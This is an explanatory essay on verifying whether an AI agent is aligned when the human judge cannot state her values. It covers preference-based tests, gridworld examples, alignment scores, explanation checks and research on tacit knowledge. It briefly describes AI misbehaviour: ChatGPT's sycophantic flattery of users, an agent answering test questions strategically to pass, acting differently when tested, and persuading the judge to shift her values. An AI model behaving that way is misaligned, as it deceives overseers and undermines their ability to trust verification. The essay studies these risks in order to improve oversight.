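# Whether people who cannot state their values can verify that an agent is aligned

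## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment verification means deciding whether an already trained AI agent acts on a person's values. This would be fairly straightforward if people could write down their values and compare the agent's behavior with the list, but often they cannot. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he is about to leave his job to look after his father, and asks for help tidying up his resignation letter. One version of the assistant tidies the letter and asks whether he has looked into unpaid leave. Another tidies it and adds that only a truly good son would do this. A woman who reads both replies is sure that the one with the compliment is wrong, but has trouble saying which rule it breaks. She first suggests that assistants should not praise people, but she would be glad to see one praise someone for finishing a marathon. She then suggests that they should keep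 out of family decisions, but the question about unpaid leave also bears on the decision, and she liked it. Finally, she suggests that they should say nothing false, but the man may well be a good son. She stops looking for a rule, though she still thinks the reply is wrong.

A case of this kind took place in April 2025, before an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with a new model to get a feel for it, relying partly on judgment and taste. Some of these testers reported that the new model "felt" slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users to please them. The automated evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the model within days and later called the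 release the wrong decision. OpenAI already had a written document, its Model Spec, that discourages sycophancy, and the testers knew it well but did not connect their unease to that rule.

The woman in the example is a judge, meaning the person who assesses the agent. Her values are implicit, which means she can express them by choosing but cannot write them down as a rule. Explicit values are written in a form that someone else could apply, such as a list of requirements or a reward function (a formula that gives every situation a score). Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Value Alignment Verification*, which set out verification as a formal problem. Their motivation was the most general setting, in which a person with implicit values tests an agent whose values are just as hard to read. They began with an idealized case, in which both sides have explicit values,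 and left many questions about the general setting for later. Researchers do not always have explicit values to offer either. Most of the alignment papers that Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* never define values and use preferences instead.

### Verification and training

Much of the technical work on alignment concerns training an agent to do what people want. Verification checks the agent after training. Brown and colleagues compare it to a driver's test, which an examiner can give to any candidate, whoever taught them. The judge asks a limited number of questions, then passes or fails the agent. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term forward alignment for training and backward alignment for evaluating and governing systems afterwards, which includes verification.

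Training and verification tolerate different mistakes. In training, one careless choice by a judge is one data point among hundreds or thousands, and other choices can outweigh it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early demonstration of training on human choices, assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten and built that assumption into the formula used to learn from the answers. The result of verification is a verdict, which someone will use to decide whether to put the agent to work. But verification also requires less of the judge, who only has to tell whether the agent's values are close enough, without teaching it anything or working out exactly what those values are.

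In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for training agents on human feedback, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how anyone would know that the training had worked. Even if a method would learn a person's values given unlimited feedback, that is weak evidence that a particular agent has learned them from the feedback it received. Another problem arises when the same people provide the feedback and check the result. If the woman above has a weakness for confident prose, and developers train the assistant on her choices, the assistant will learn to write confident prose, and she will then be inclined to approve it.

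### Three ways of being unable to state a value

People may say "I can't say what rule it breaks" for several reasons that have little in common. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring values that shift easily, mentions three: they may have an opinion that is not in words, have one that is not in numbers, or not know what they want.

People may be unable to state their values because they lack the words. A standard example in philosophy is Carmita Wood, whose story *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) retells from Miranda Fricker's work. Wood left a job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department because her boss kept making unwanted sexual advances. To claim unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she had quit. The concept of sexual harassment was not yet widely understood, and the available labels, such as flirting or office humor, did not fit. She gave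 "personal reasons" and did not get the insurance.

This is in some ways the mildest condition for verification, because the judge's verdicts can be steady and correct, and a test made of examples can capture them. The danger is in requiring the judge to state a rule anyway. A judge who has to state one will use the closest word available, and a test built from that word will test for something other than the judge's values.

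Other people can name their values but cannot say exactly how much weight each one carries. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, listed five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favors, to do good, and not to harm others. He thought some were generally weightier than others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also held that no general rules settle how they compare in a given case. In one example, someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee comes upon an accident and could save lives by staying. Ross judged that helping the victims outweighs the promise, but he had no formula for deriving that verdict from the two duties. Such a comparison does not require a common unit. As a geometric parallel, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*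 (2007) notes that the ancient Greeks could tell that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not express exactly how much longer.

A written list can also mislead even when every item on it is right. An agent could agree with the judge about each of the five duties and still make the wrong trade-off whenever two of them conflict. So a test has to include conflicts between duties. Five duties make ten pairs, and each pair can conflict at low stakes or high ones, among strangers or within a family, so any test of reasonable length will leave out most of the cases.

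Other judges have no settled preference to state. The woman with the two replies may never have thought about how much an assistant should say about duties to parents. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. As they do, they pick up cues, some from people who want a particular answer. Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that asking for a preference often constructs it. On that view, asking the woman which reply was warmer, instead of which was better, might have left her equally sure of the opposite verdict.

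This condition is the most serious obstacle to verification, which requires an existing value for the agent to match. If the value forms during the test, whoever writes the questions influences the result. A persuasive agent can also influence it, and could pass by shaping what the judge values.

Unsettled values are easy to confuse with settled values that do not rank the options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over what such cases show. If some of these options have no ranking, a test that makes the judge pick one career and then fails every agent that picks the other rejects those agents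 without good reason.

All of these conditions can feel the same to the judge, like a strong verdict that comes without a rule. One judge can also be in several of them at once, depending on the question. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes human values as competing, changing, sensitive to context and hard to express, which is consistent with all of these conditions.

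### Grounds for optimism and for doubt

The optimistic view rests on the everyday observation that people can recognize many things they cannot specify. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. A reward function for a backflip is hard to write, and a person may be unable to demonstrate one well with a robot's body. But a person can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip, so the researchers had people choose between clips and fitted a reward function to their choices. Leike and colleagues turned this observation into an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish to ask whether it is easier to write a good poem or to pick the better of two.

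Developers still rely on people's judgments to train agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a program cannot easily verify properties like helpfulness and safety, and describes training with a mix of automatic checks, written scoring lists and reward models calibrated to human judgments. If people's choices carry enough information to train an agent, it is natural to think they also carry enough to test one.

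That is a good argument, but it has a gap, because recognizing good behavior can be easier than specifying it and still be hard. Someone judging a backflip can see all of it in the clip, but someone reading the reply to the man with the resignation letter can't fully tell from the reply alone whether the advice was good for him.

People who rely on a judge may doubt a verdict they cannot check. Anyone can check a judge who applies a written standard by comparing the reply with the standard, but a judge without one gives them nothing to compare the verdict with. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project that collected both rankings and written reasons from members of the public, makes this point about preference data. A choice shows which reply someone preferred but not why, while written reasons can be audited and debated. The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar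 complaint in 1971 about views like Ross's. Without reasonable criteria for weighing principles, he wrote, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end".

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it, but they allow that it may be no easier when the answer is a plain yes or no without an explanation. Whether an agent is aligned is a yes-or-no question, so someone checking a judge's unexplained verdict may have about as much work to do as the judge had.

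A more radical doubt is that the judge has nothing to be right about. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* quotes Wittgenstein on a person who tries to give a sign meaning by inner pointing alone. For such a person, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so they cannot tell a proper use of the sign from a mistaken one, and talk of "right" has no place. A judge of AI systems is only partly like this person, because her choices are public, other people can dispute them, and she can visibly contradict herself.

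Großmann's version is harder to dismiss. If nobody fixes the target independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a name for whatever went wrong. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might reasonably count as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect. A judge with implicit values has, by definition, not written the target down, but she can still commit to choices before she sees the agent, and a record of those choices is a kind of target.

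### Errors, reliability and validity

A false pass is a misaligned agent that the test accepts, and a false alarm is an aligned agent that the test rejects. Brown and colleagues call the rates of these errors the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and their formal definition of the problem sets an upper limit on each. Suppose a judge assesses 100 agents, 90 of them aligned, and that, for now, somebody knows which.

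| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents | 81 | 9 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Misaligned agents | 3 (false passes) | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge is right 88 times out of 100. A judge that accepted every agent would be right 90 times and would let through all ten misaligned agents, so accuracy alone is close to useless here. The judge wrongly accepts three of the ten misaligned agents and wrongly rejects nine of the 90 aligned ones. Because aligned agents are so common in this example, nine of its 16 rejections are mistakes. Which error matters more depends on the agent's job. Wrongly rejecting an agent may delay its developer by some weeks, while wrongly accepting one could do far more harm if it has access to people's bank accounts.

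If OpenAI had acted on the ChatGPT testers' unease, the case would go in the table as a correct rejection. OpenAI does not report how many earlier launches made testers uneasy when nothing was wrong. The episode is evidence that such feelings can be informative, but it is little evidence of how often they are.

Filling in the table requires a criterion, an independent outcome against which to check a judgment's accuracy. For a weather forecast, the criterion is the next day's weather. For alignment, a researcher can plant a known fault in an agent and see whether the judge finds it, which tests the judge's accuracy on that kind of fault. A criterion is hardest to find when the agent should match the judge's own unstated values, because most of the evidence about those values is more verdicts from the same judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats human judgments as ground truth when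 calibrating its reward models. This is a sensible way to train, but it can't show that the judgments themselves are mistaken.

Reliability is how far repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it should. Suppose the judge in the table assesses the same 100 agents a month later and gives the same 100 verdicts. Her judgments are perfectly reliable, but three misaligned agents have now passed twice. A colleague who shares her weakness for confident prose may well pass them too. Averaging over repeated judgments reduces errors that vary from one occasion to the next, such as those caused by tiredness or a misread sentence, but not errors that everyone makes every time. Low reliability is still a problem, because if the judge accepts an agent one week and rejects it the next, and neither the agent nor her values have changed, at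 least one of the verdicts is wrong.

### The working parts of a verdict

A verdict on whether an agent is aligned depends on several conditions, and it can be wrong if any of them fails. Someone must turn the judge's implicit values into a test, often using comparative judgment, in which the judge chooses the better of two outputs or behaviors instead of scoring each alone. The judge must be able to judge well without stating the rule they are using, an ability psychologists study as tacit knowledge. The preferences behind the choices must be the judge's own and must stay stable.

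Someone then has to combine the evidence. Suppose a judge has read forty replies and found thirty-six good and four troubling. The judge can reach an overall verdict without a fixed rule, which is called holistic judgment, or someone can apply a fixed formula to the forty assessments, which is called mechanical combination. The two methods can give different results for the same replies. With several judges, it also matters how much they agree and whether a shared mistake explains the agreement.

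A rubric is a written list of criteria, or rubric items, that judges score separately and combine by a stated rule. It makes their work easier to inspect and lets a model judge, an AI system that assesses the agent, do part of it. But somebody has to write the items, which again requires people to state their values. The evidence is also limited to the agent's behavior in situations that somebody thought to set up, so even a judge who made no mistakes about those would not have seen how the agent behaves in others.

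## Building an alignment test from a person's choices

Brown and colleagues formalize the driver's test by treating values as a reward function. Their definition of alignment uses the judge's reward function to score what the robot (their term for the agent) does. The robot does not need to have the same reward function as the judge. For example, a robot that values everything exactly twice as much as the judge will make the same choices, so there is no reason to fail it.

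### Values as weights

They assume that the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features, which means multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In one of their examples, a robot moves one cell at a time around a small grid that represents an island. The goal is a green cell, white cells are land and blue cells are water. The judge's weights are 50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue, so a step on land slightly reduces the total reward, and a step into the water subtracts as much as reaching the goal adds.

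A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a given cell is the expected total reward from there under the judge's weights, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy is ε-value aligned if its value is within ε of the best possible value from every starting cell. Suppose the best route from some cell crosses three white cells to the goal and is worth 47 without discounting, but the robot takes a detour over two more white cells that is worth 45. The detour is acceptable if ε is 2 but not if ε is 1. If ε is zero, the robot has to do as well as possible from every cell, which Brown and colleagues call exact value alignment. Including every cell makes the condition demanding, because a robot that behaves perfectly from its usual starting cell but walks into the water from a remote corner is misaligned.

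The ideal test is the smallest set of questions that keeps the rates of false passes and false alarms within their limits. The threshold ε separates aligned robots from misaligned ones.

### How a preference becomes a constraint

A trajectory is a record of what happens from start to finish, such as a route across the island. Suppose someone offers the robot a choice between trajectories A and B. Let F(A) be the list of how many green, white and blue cells A visits, and let w be the robot's list of weights. The robot's total reward for A is then w · F(A), where the dot means multiplying each count by its weight and adding up. (With discounting, later cells count for less.) The robot prefers A to B when

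w · (F(A) − F(B)) > 0.

Anyone can count the cells, so only the weights are unknown. Any set of three weights is a point in three-dimensional space, and the inequality divides that space into two half-spaces along a plane through the origin. One half-space contains all the weights that would make a robot prefer A, and the other contains those that would make it prefer B. If the judge prefers A, the robot's weights should be on A's side.

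Each further question makes another cut, and the robot's weights must be on the judge's side of every cut. With the right set of questions, the region that remains is a flat-sided shape called the aligned reward polytope. Brown and colleagues show which cuts are enough when the judge can write down her weights. In each cell, they compare each of the judge's best actions with each worse action, assuming that the judge's best policy is followed afterwards. If the robot's weights rank the best action strictly higher in every comparison, every policy that is best under the robot's weights is also best under the judge's.

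The word "strictly" rules out indifferent robots. A robot whose weights are all zero has no reason to avoid the water or do anything else. Brown and colleagues started from an older construction by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which collects all the reward functions that could explain a given policy. That collection always includes the all-zero function, which is consistent with any behavior, so they require a strict preference to exclude it.

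The proof guarantees that every robot whose weights are inside the polytope is aligned. It does not rule out aligned robots with weights outside the polytope, so the test may wrongly reject some robots.

### Two questions for the island

On the island, two preference questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the other that it would rather walk on land than in water. This example simplifies the routes and leaves out discounting.

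In the goal question, route A crosses one white cell and reaches the green one, while route B crosses four white cells and never reaches it. Route A has one more green cell and three fewer white ones, so a robot passes if green − 3 × white is above zero, where each color name stands for the robot's weight on that color. In the water question, route C crosses three white cells, while route D crosses one white cell and two blue ones. A robot passes if 2 × white − 2 × blue is above zero.

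| | Weights (green, white, blue) | Goal question | Water question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 50, −1, −50 | 53 | 98 |
| Robot that likes water | 50, −1, 10 | 53, passes | −22, fails |
| Robot that slightly dislikes water | 50, −1, −3 | 53, passes | 4, passes |

The robot with a hidden preference for water gets the goal question right by the same margin as the judge, because neither route in that question touches the water. In the water question, it scores route C at −3 and route D at 19, so it picks D and fails. Someone who had asked it only about routes on dry land would have found nothing wrong.

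The robot that slightly dislikes water passes both questions, although its weight for blue is far from the judge's. The guarantee covers only the island the test was made for, and this difference can matter on other maps. If one blue cell were a shortcut past ten white ones, the judge would walk around it, for a penalty of 10 instead of 50, while this robot would go through the water, for a penalty of 3 instead of 10.

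### Questions a robot can answer

The tester can ask the robot about more than its preferences. If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough, because the tester can check directly whether they are inside the polytope. If it can only report its reward for particular situations, the tester needs at most one answer per feature (three on the island) to solve for the weights. Preference questions take more work, but the number needed grows slowly because random comparisons shrink the remaining region exponentially. In all of these cases, a judge with explicit values can verify alignment exactly, provided the robot is rational and uses the same features.

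Many agents cannot reliably report their own rewards, so the tester can only put the agent in a situation and see what it does. This is called an action query. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of action queries can verify exact alignment if the tester sees only samples of the agent's actions and assumes nothing about its policy, because the agent may act partly at random. Suppose that in one cell by the shore a robot takes the right step 99 times in 100 and otherwise walks into the water. A tester who watches it there 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no mistake. After 1,000 times the chance is about 0.004%, which is still not zero. This is also only one cell, and a car on a road can be in an unlimited number of situations.

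Approximate tests are still possible, and Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing where to watch:

- The critical-state method picks states where the best action is much better than the average one. It asked many redundant questions, and on larger grids it asked more of them even when the reward function was no more complicated.
- A method borrowed from machine teaching picks states along the routes that would best teach the judge's reward function to a learner. It was nearly perfect on random grids but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.
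- A method based on the polytope picks only the states behind its essential constraints. It needed fewer questions than the others and produced more false passes than machine teaching.

All three are designed never to reject an aligned robot, so any mistakes they make are false passes.

### When the judge cannot write down the weights

A judge with implicit values has no weights to build a polytope from, but she can choose between trajectories. Each choice gives a half-space, just as a robot's choice does. Brown and colleagues propose a procedure that collects her choices and turns some of them into a test.

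An algorithm first asks her to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair to learn as much as possible about what she wants. From her answers it infers a distribution over weights, giving higher probability to weights that fit her answers well. It then removes duplicate questions, since such algorithms may repeat a question in case the person answered carelessly.

The algorithm then averages the weights in the distribution and uses the result to estimate how much better one trajectory in each pair is than the other. It drops any question where the estimated gap is less than ε, because a robot that is close enough to aligned could reasonably answer it the other way.

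Finally, it removes questions whose answers follow from the others. If the judge prefers green to white and white to blue, there is no need to ask about green and blue. The robot then answers the remaining questions and passes if it agrees with the judge on all of them.

The inferred weights only help to select the questions, and the answer key consists of the judge's own choices. This suits someone who cannot state her values, because nobody ever has to put them into words. It also makes the test sensitive to her mistakes. Suppose she answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in training, and half of those random answers are wrong. A test of six questions then has about a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a perfectly aligned robot would fail for getting that question right. Dropping close calls helps, since people are more likely to make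 mistakes when two options are nearly equal, but it does not help with mistakes about large differences.

False alarms also arise because the algorithm chose its questions to learn about the judge, and these questions are not always good for testing a robot. Many compare two bad trajectories, such as driving off the road and driving into another car. A robot that would never do either may still fail because it ranks them differently from the judge. Brown and colleagues also tried generating new questions from the inferred weights, but with larger tests, these comparisons between bad options made the test so strict that almost no robot passed.

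### Results in a driving simulator

They tried the procedure in a driving simulator, where each question shows two possible paths for a car that shares the road with another car. In the main experiment, the judge was a program with a hidden reward function, which answered up to 100 questions. The researchers then generated many candidate reward functions, about half of them aligned, and checked whether the test sorted them correctly. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 original questions. Asking the judge more questions consistently improved accuracy, but the gains were minimal beyond 50.

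The six-question test is impressive because it captures nearly everything revealed by a much longer set of questions. But the criterion for alignment was fairly easy to satisfy. The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward function on all the questions with large enough gaps, out of more than 1,000 that the same algorithm had generated. The result shows that a few questions can stand in for many of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence that a robot that passes will drive as the judge wants.

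With real human preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, reached at an ε of about 1 after the researchers tried many values. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since they had aimed for a balanced set of candidates. With a smaller ε, more aligned candidates failed, and with a larger one, more misaligned candidates passed. This was a small pilot, and the preferences were the researchers' own. To decide whether a candidate was really aligned, they computed one optimal trajectory for it and judged by watching whether it looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it does not examine situations that a sensible driver would rarely reach.

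It is unclear what went wrong in the other 28% of cases. The human choices may have been inconsistent, since people's preferences can shift between questions. The features may have left out something the researchers cared about when they watched the cars. Or the test may have correctly judged a candidate that the researchers mislabeled, which could easily happen if it drove well on the one trajectory they watched and badly elsewhere. The pilot shows that human choices carry some usable information about alignment, but the gap between 72% and 100% does not measure how much worse people are than a simulated judge, because the two experiments also used different criteria.

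### What the guarantees assume

Brown and colleagues consider shared linear features their biggest assumption. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because features can be arbitrarily complex, including features learned by a neural network. Brown and colleagues also point to methods that let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's feedback and ask for new ones. Even an imperfect set of features may give a useful approximation.

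The woman with the two replies to the resignation letter shows where the assumption could fail. She likes praise after a marathon but dislikes it in the reply about the man's father, so no single weight on "contains praise" can match her choices. A feature such as "praise that puts pressure on a decision" might work, but somebody has to think of it or a network has to learn it. She cannot easily check whether a network has learned it, because she does not know which feature to look for.

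Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) tested part of this assumption in a published reproduction, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*. They spent about two months rebuilding the method from scratch, with some help from the original code and its authors. They also extended it to gridworlds where the reward is not a linear function of the features, and to robots with more available actions. They report high accuracy and low rates of both kinds of error. This is good evidence that the method works on small grids and can still work when the reward is not linear. But the extensions were all in gridworlds, so they provide little evidence about whether a test built from a real person's choices would do better than the 72% in the pilot.

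Assuming that the robot is rational means assuming that it always acts to maximize some fixed reward function. This lets a tester learn about the robot's weights from a few answers and predict its behavior in situations nobody asked about. An agent whose choices depend on how someone words the request may not have one set of weights. Its answers could all fall on the judge's side of the cuts during the test, and it could still behave badly afterward.

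The test also depends on the robot answering truthfully. If the robot that likes water knows which answer the judge wants, it can choose the dry route in the water question and pass without changing its weights. A judge who watches the robot's actions doesn't have to trust its reports, but an agent may also act differently when it is being tested.

Without assumptions like these, any test is limited. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general verification method can pass every aligned system and reject every misaligned one while always finishing in a reasonable time. This does not contradict Brown and colleagues, whose guarantees cover rational robots with known features. The limit concerns the worst cases that a universal method would have to handle, and particular cases can still be easy.

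### A test for every environment

One test from Brown and colleagues would catch the robot that slightly dislikes water. They prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards.

The test offers the robot gambles. If the judge's rewards on the island are rescaled so that the worst cell, blue, is 0 and the best, green, is 1, then white is 0.49. In both test environments, a robot on a white cell can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to green or blue. The chance of green is 48% in one environment and 50% in the other. For the judge, the first gamble is slightly worse than white and the second slightly better, so an aligned robot should stay in the first environment and gamble in the second. A robot that does both must value white at between 0.48 and 0.50 on the same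 scale.

The robot that slightly dislikes water has weights of 50 for green, −1 for white and −3 for blue. A 48% chance of green and a 52% chance of blue is worth about 22 to it, far more than the −1 it gets for staying on white. It therefore gambles when it should stay, and fails the test.

The margin depends on ε. Small errors in the reward for each step add up over time, and they can make the judge's best policy look worse to the robot and a bad one look better. To keep the total loss within ε, the error in each reward must be at most ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.2 on the rescaled rewards, the margin is 0.01, as in the example.

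This result assumes an explicit human and an explicit robot, which is a serious restriction here. The tester needs the number 0.49 to set up the gambles, and a judge who cannot state her values does not have it. The count of two queries also understates how much information the test requires, since each query asks for the robot's complete policy, meaning its choice in every state of the environment. The judge would also need to build environments in which a robot can move permanently to the best or worst state with a chosen probability, which is simple in a gridworld but probably impossible for most of what people care about.

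### Measuring the degree of alignment

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) object that Brown and colleagues' approach gives only a binary answer and defines alignment by optimal behavior. Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently, which matters while an agent is still learning and often acts suboptimally. They propose a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward function gives. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

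In one example, a reward function gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings differ on that pair and match on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A verdict should not rest on the score alone, because a reward function that differed from the person only on two ways of parking could get the same 0.67 as this one, which differs on whether to risk a crash.

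The score seems to need few comparisons. In a simple environment where an agent must find food and water, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. In a study with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning (training agents through rewards), participants picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking they were trying to match came from the task's official performance measure, not a person. The study shows that the score helps people use a ranking they already have, but it did not test how good a ranking a real judge would provide.

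A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), did use a person's choices. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from a moon-landing game and chose the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then watched 15 of the pairs and tried to set eight reward weights to match the researcher's preferences. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners could see the score, and 20% of the time when they could not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study also assumed that the eight features were enough to describe the goal, so it did not test what happens when a judge cares about something not among them.

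The same researchers also turned the score into a training method and proved, under idealized conditions, that noisy choices do not change its optimal solution. Choices can be much noisier for some pairs than for others, as long as each one is more likely to be right than wrong. This is encouraging for a judge who hesitates over close calls, but the proof does not cover a judge who reliably gets some kind of comparison wrong.

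### Checking the reasons as well

A more basic weakness of rankings is that a robot can rank everything correctly for the wrong reason. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a self-driving car trained on examples in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. No example contains a dog alone. The car may have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All of these rules fit the data, and a test made from the same kind of examples cannot distinguish them. Mahmud and colleagues criticize Brown and colleagues' test on these grounds, saying it cannot verify performance in novel situations.

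Their alternative is to ask the car to explain how much each feature contributes to its reward. Their paper *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets a dog with a person. It might report 0.5 for the combination of a pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 for the pedestrian and 0.15 for the dogs. From the low number for dogs, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a dog alone, although nobody has shown it one. If the tester rejects the explanation, the car offers another, the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning, and the car updates its reward function.

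More rankings did not substitute for feedback on explanations. In simulations of five simple tasks, prediction accuracy on new situations stopped improving after 128 ranked trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones. In the dog-walking task, a car that learned from rankings alone averaged −4.19 points, while one that also received feedback on its explanations averaged −2.01, close to the best possible score of −2.00. The type of explanation also mattered. With saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature matters but not whether it counts for or against, the average fell to −15.6.

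*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether explanations of reward models, which score the responses of language models, are true. It generates possible explanations for why one response scored higher than another, then edits the responses to see if the scores change as expected. If the explanation is that the model rewards flattery, adding flattery to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses examples of a language model's behavior to infer a distribution over the objectives that could have produced them, which people can then audit. It has been tried on the tasks of making models less toxic and more helpful.

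These methods reveal more about the agent than a list of its choices does, but they require more of the judge. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward, one exact explanation from the tester is enough to determine all the weights. This is because the explanation is itself the list of weights, so a tester who could supply it would already have explicit values. Choosing the better of two explanations is more realistic, but Mahmud and colleagues still assume that the tester can reason about rewards, for example by identifying the feature that makes a situation good or bad. The woman with the two replies tried to do that and gave up after three attempts, though she might still recognize the right explanation if shown it. The simulations can't show whether people can do this, because the results are averages over 60 computer runs with no human testers.

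## Judging without being able to give the rule

The woman who objected to the compliment about the good son tried three rules, and none of them fit her verdicts. She may have been relying on something she could not report, or she may have only disliked the tone and looked for reasons afterwards. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who make judgments without being able to state a rule for them, mostly using tasks with known right answers so they could check whether the judgments were accurate.

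### Relying on clues and attending to them

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or is entirely wrong about how.

In Polanyi's explanation, people attend to one thing by relying on their awareness of other things. A blind man with a stick attends to the pavement at its tip by relying on the pressure against his fingers. Polanyi calls the awareness of the pavement focal and the awareness of the pressure subsidiary. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say what they are relying on.

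People also recognize faces without being able to say how. The British police once kept a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, that witnesses could use to assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi thought doctors recognize diseases in much the same way.

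On Polanyi's account, the woman attends to whether the reply is right while relying on details such as its tone and timing. If she focuses on those details, she stops relying on them, and they may look different. Polanyi compares this to a batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball and swings badly. A tester should therefore record the woman's verdict before asking for her reasons. But Polanyi also thought that examining the details could deepen a judgment, provided the person then returned her attention to the whole.

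People still need tacit knowledge to apply a written rule. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi says this knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. The ChatGPT testers had similar trouble applying OpenAI's rule against sycophancy.

When Polanyi says that people "cannot tell" what they know, he allows that someone may later put this tacit knowledge into words. He accepts that researchers can film a skilled movement and identify some of its parts, but answers that the person had the skill before anyone did so. He also describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once people had identified the right ones, they could easily observe them.

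### Learning a grammar without the rules

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published a laboratory method for studying tacit knowledge. People first study strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar, a set of rules about which letters can follow which. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. In one such grammar, MTTVRX is allowed and MVRTR is not.

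Reber's participants sorted about 79% of the new strings correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%, but they could not state the grammar. The review chapter *Implicit Learning* reports that a vast number of later studies have confirmed this pattern. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing, and their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy. The analysis included only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result is a reason not to discard a judge's verdict just because it felt like a guess.

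Reber concluded that people had unconsciously learned the structure of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that people had noticed which pairs of letters were common and knew this consciously.

In their first experiment, 59 students spent ten minutes studying 20 grammatical strings. Another 30 studied only a list of letter pairs, in roughly the same proportions as in the strings. These students had no chance to learn how a whole string was built, yet their judgments of new strings did not differ from those of the students who had seen whole strings.

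The second experiment used strings made of permitted pairs in the wrong places. An English example is "ngit", whose pairs all occur in ordinary words, although no ordinary English word begins with "ng". Someone who knew the grammar would reject the experiment's strings, while someone who knew only the pairs would tend to accept them. The students' judgments were extremely poor but better than chance, so they seem to have known a little more than the pairs.

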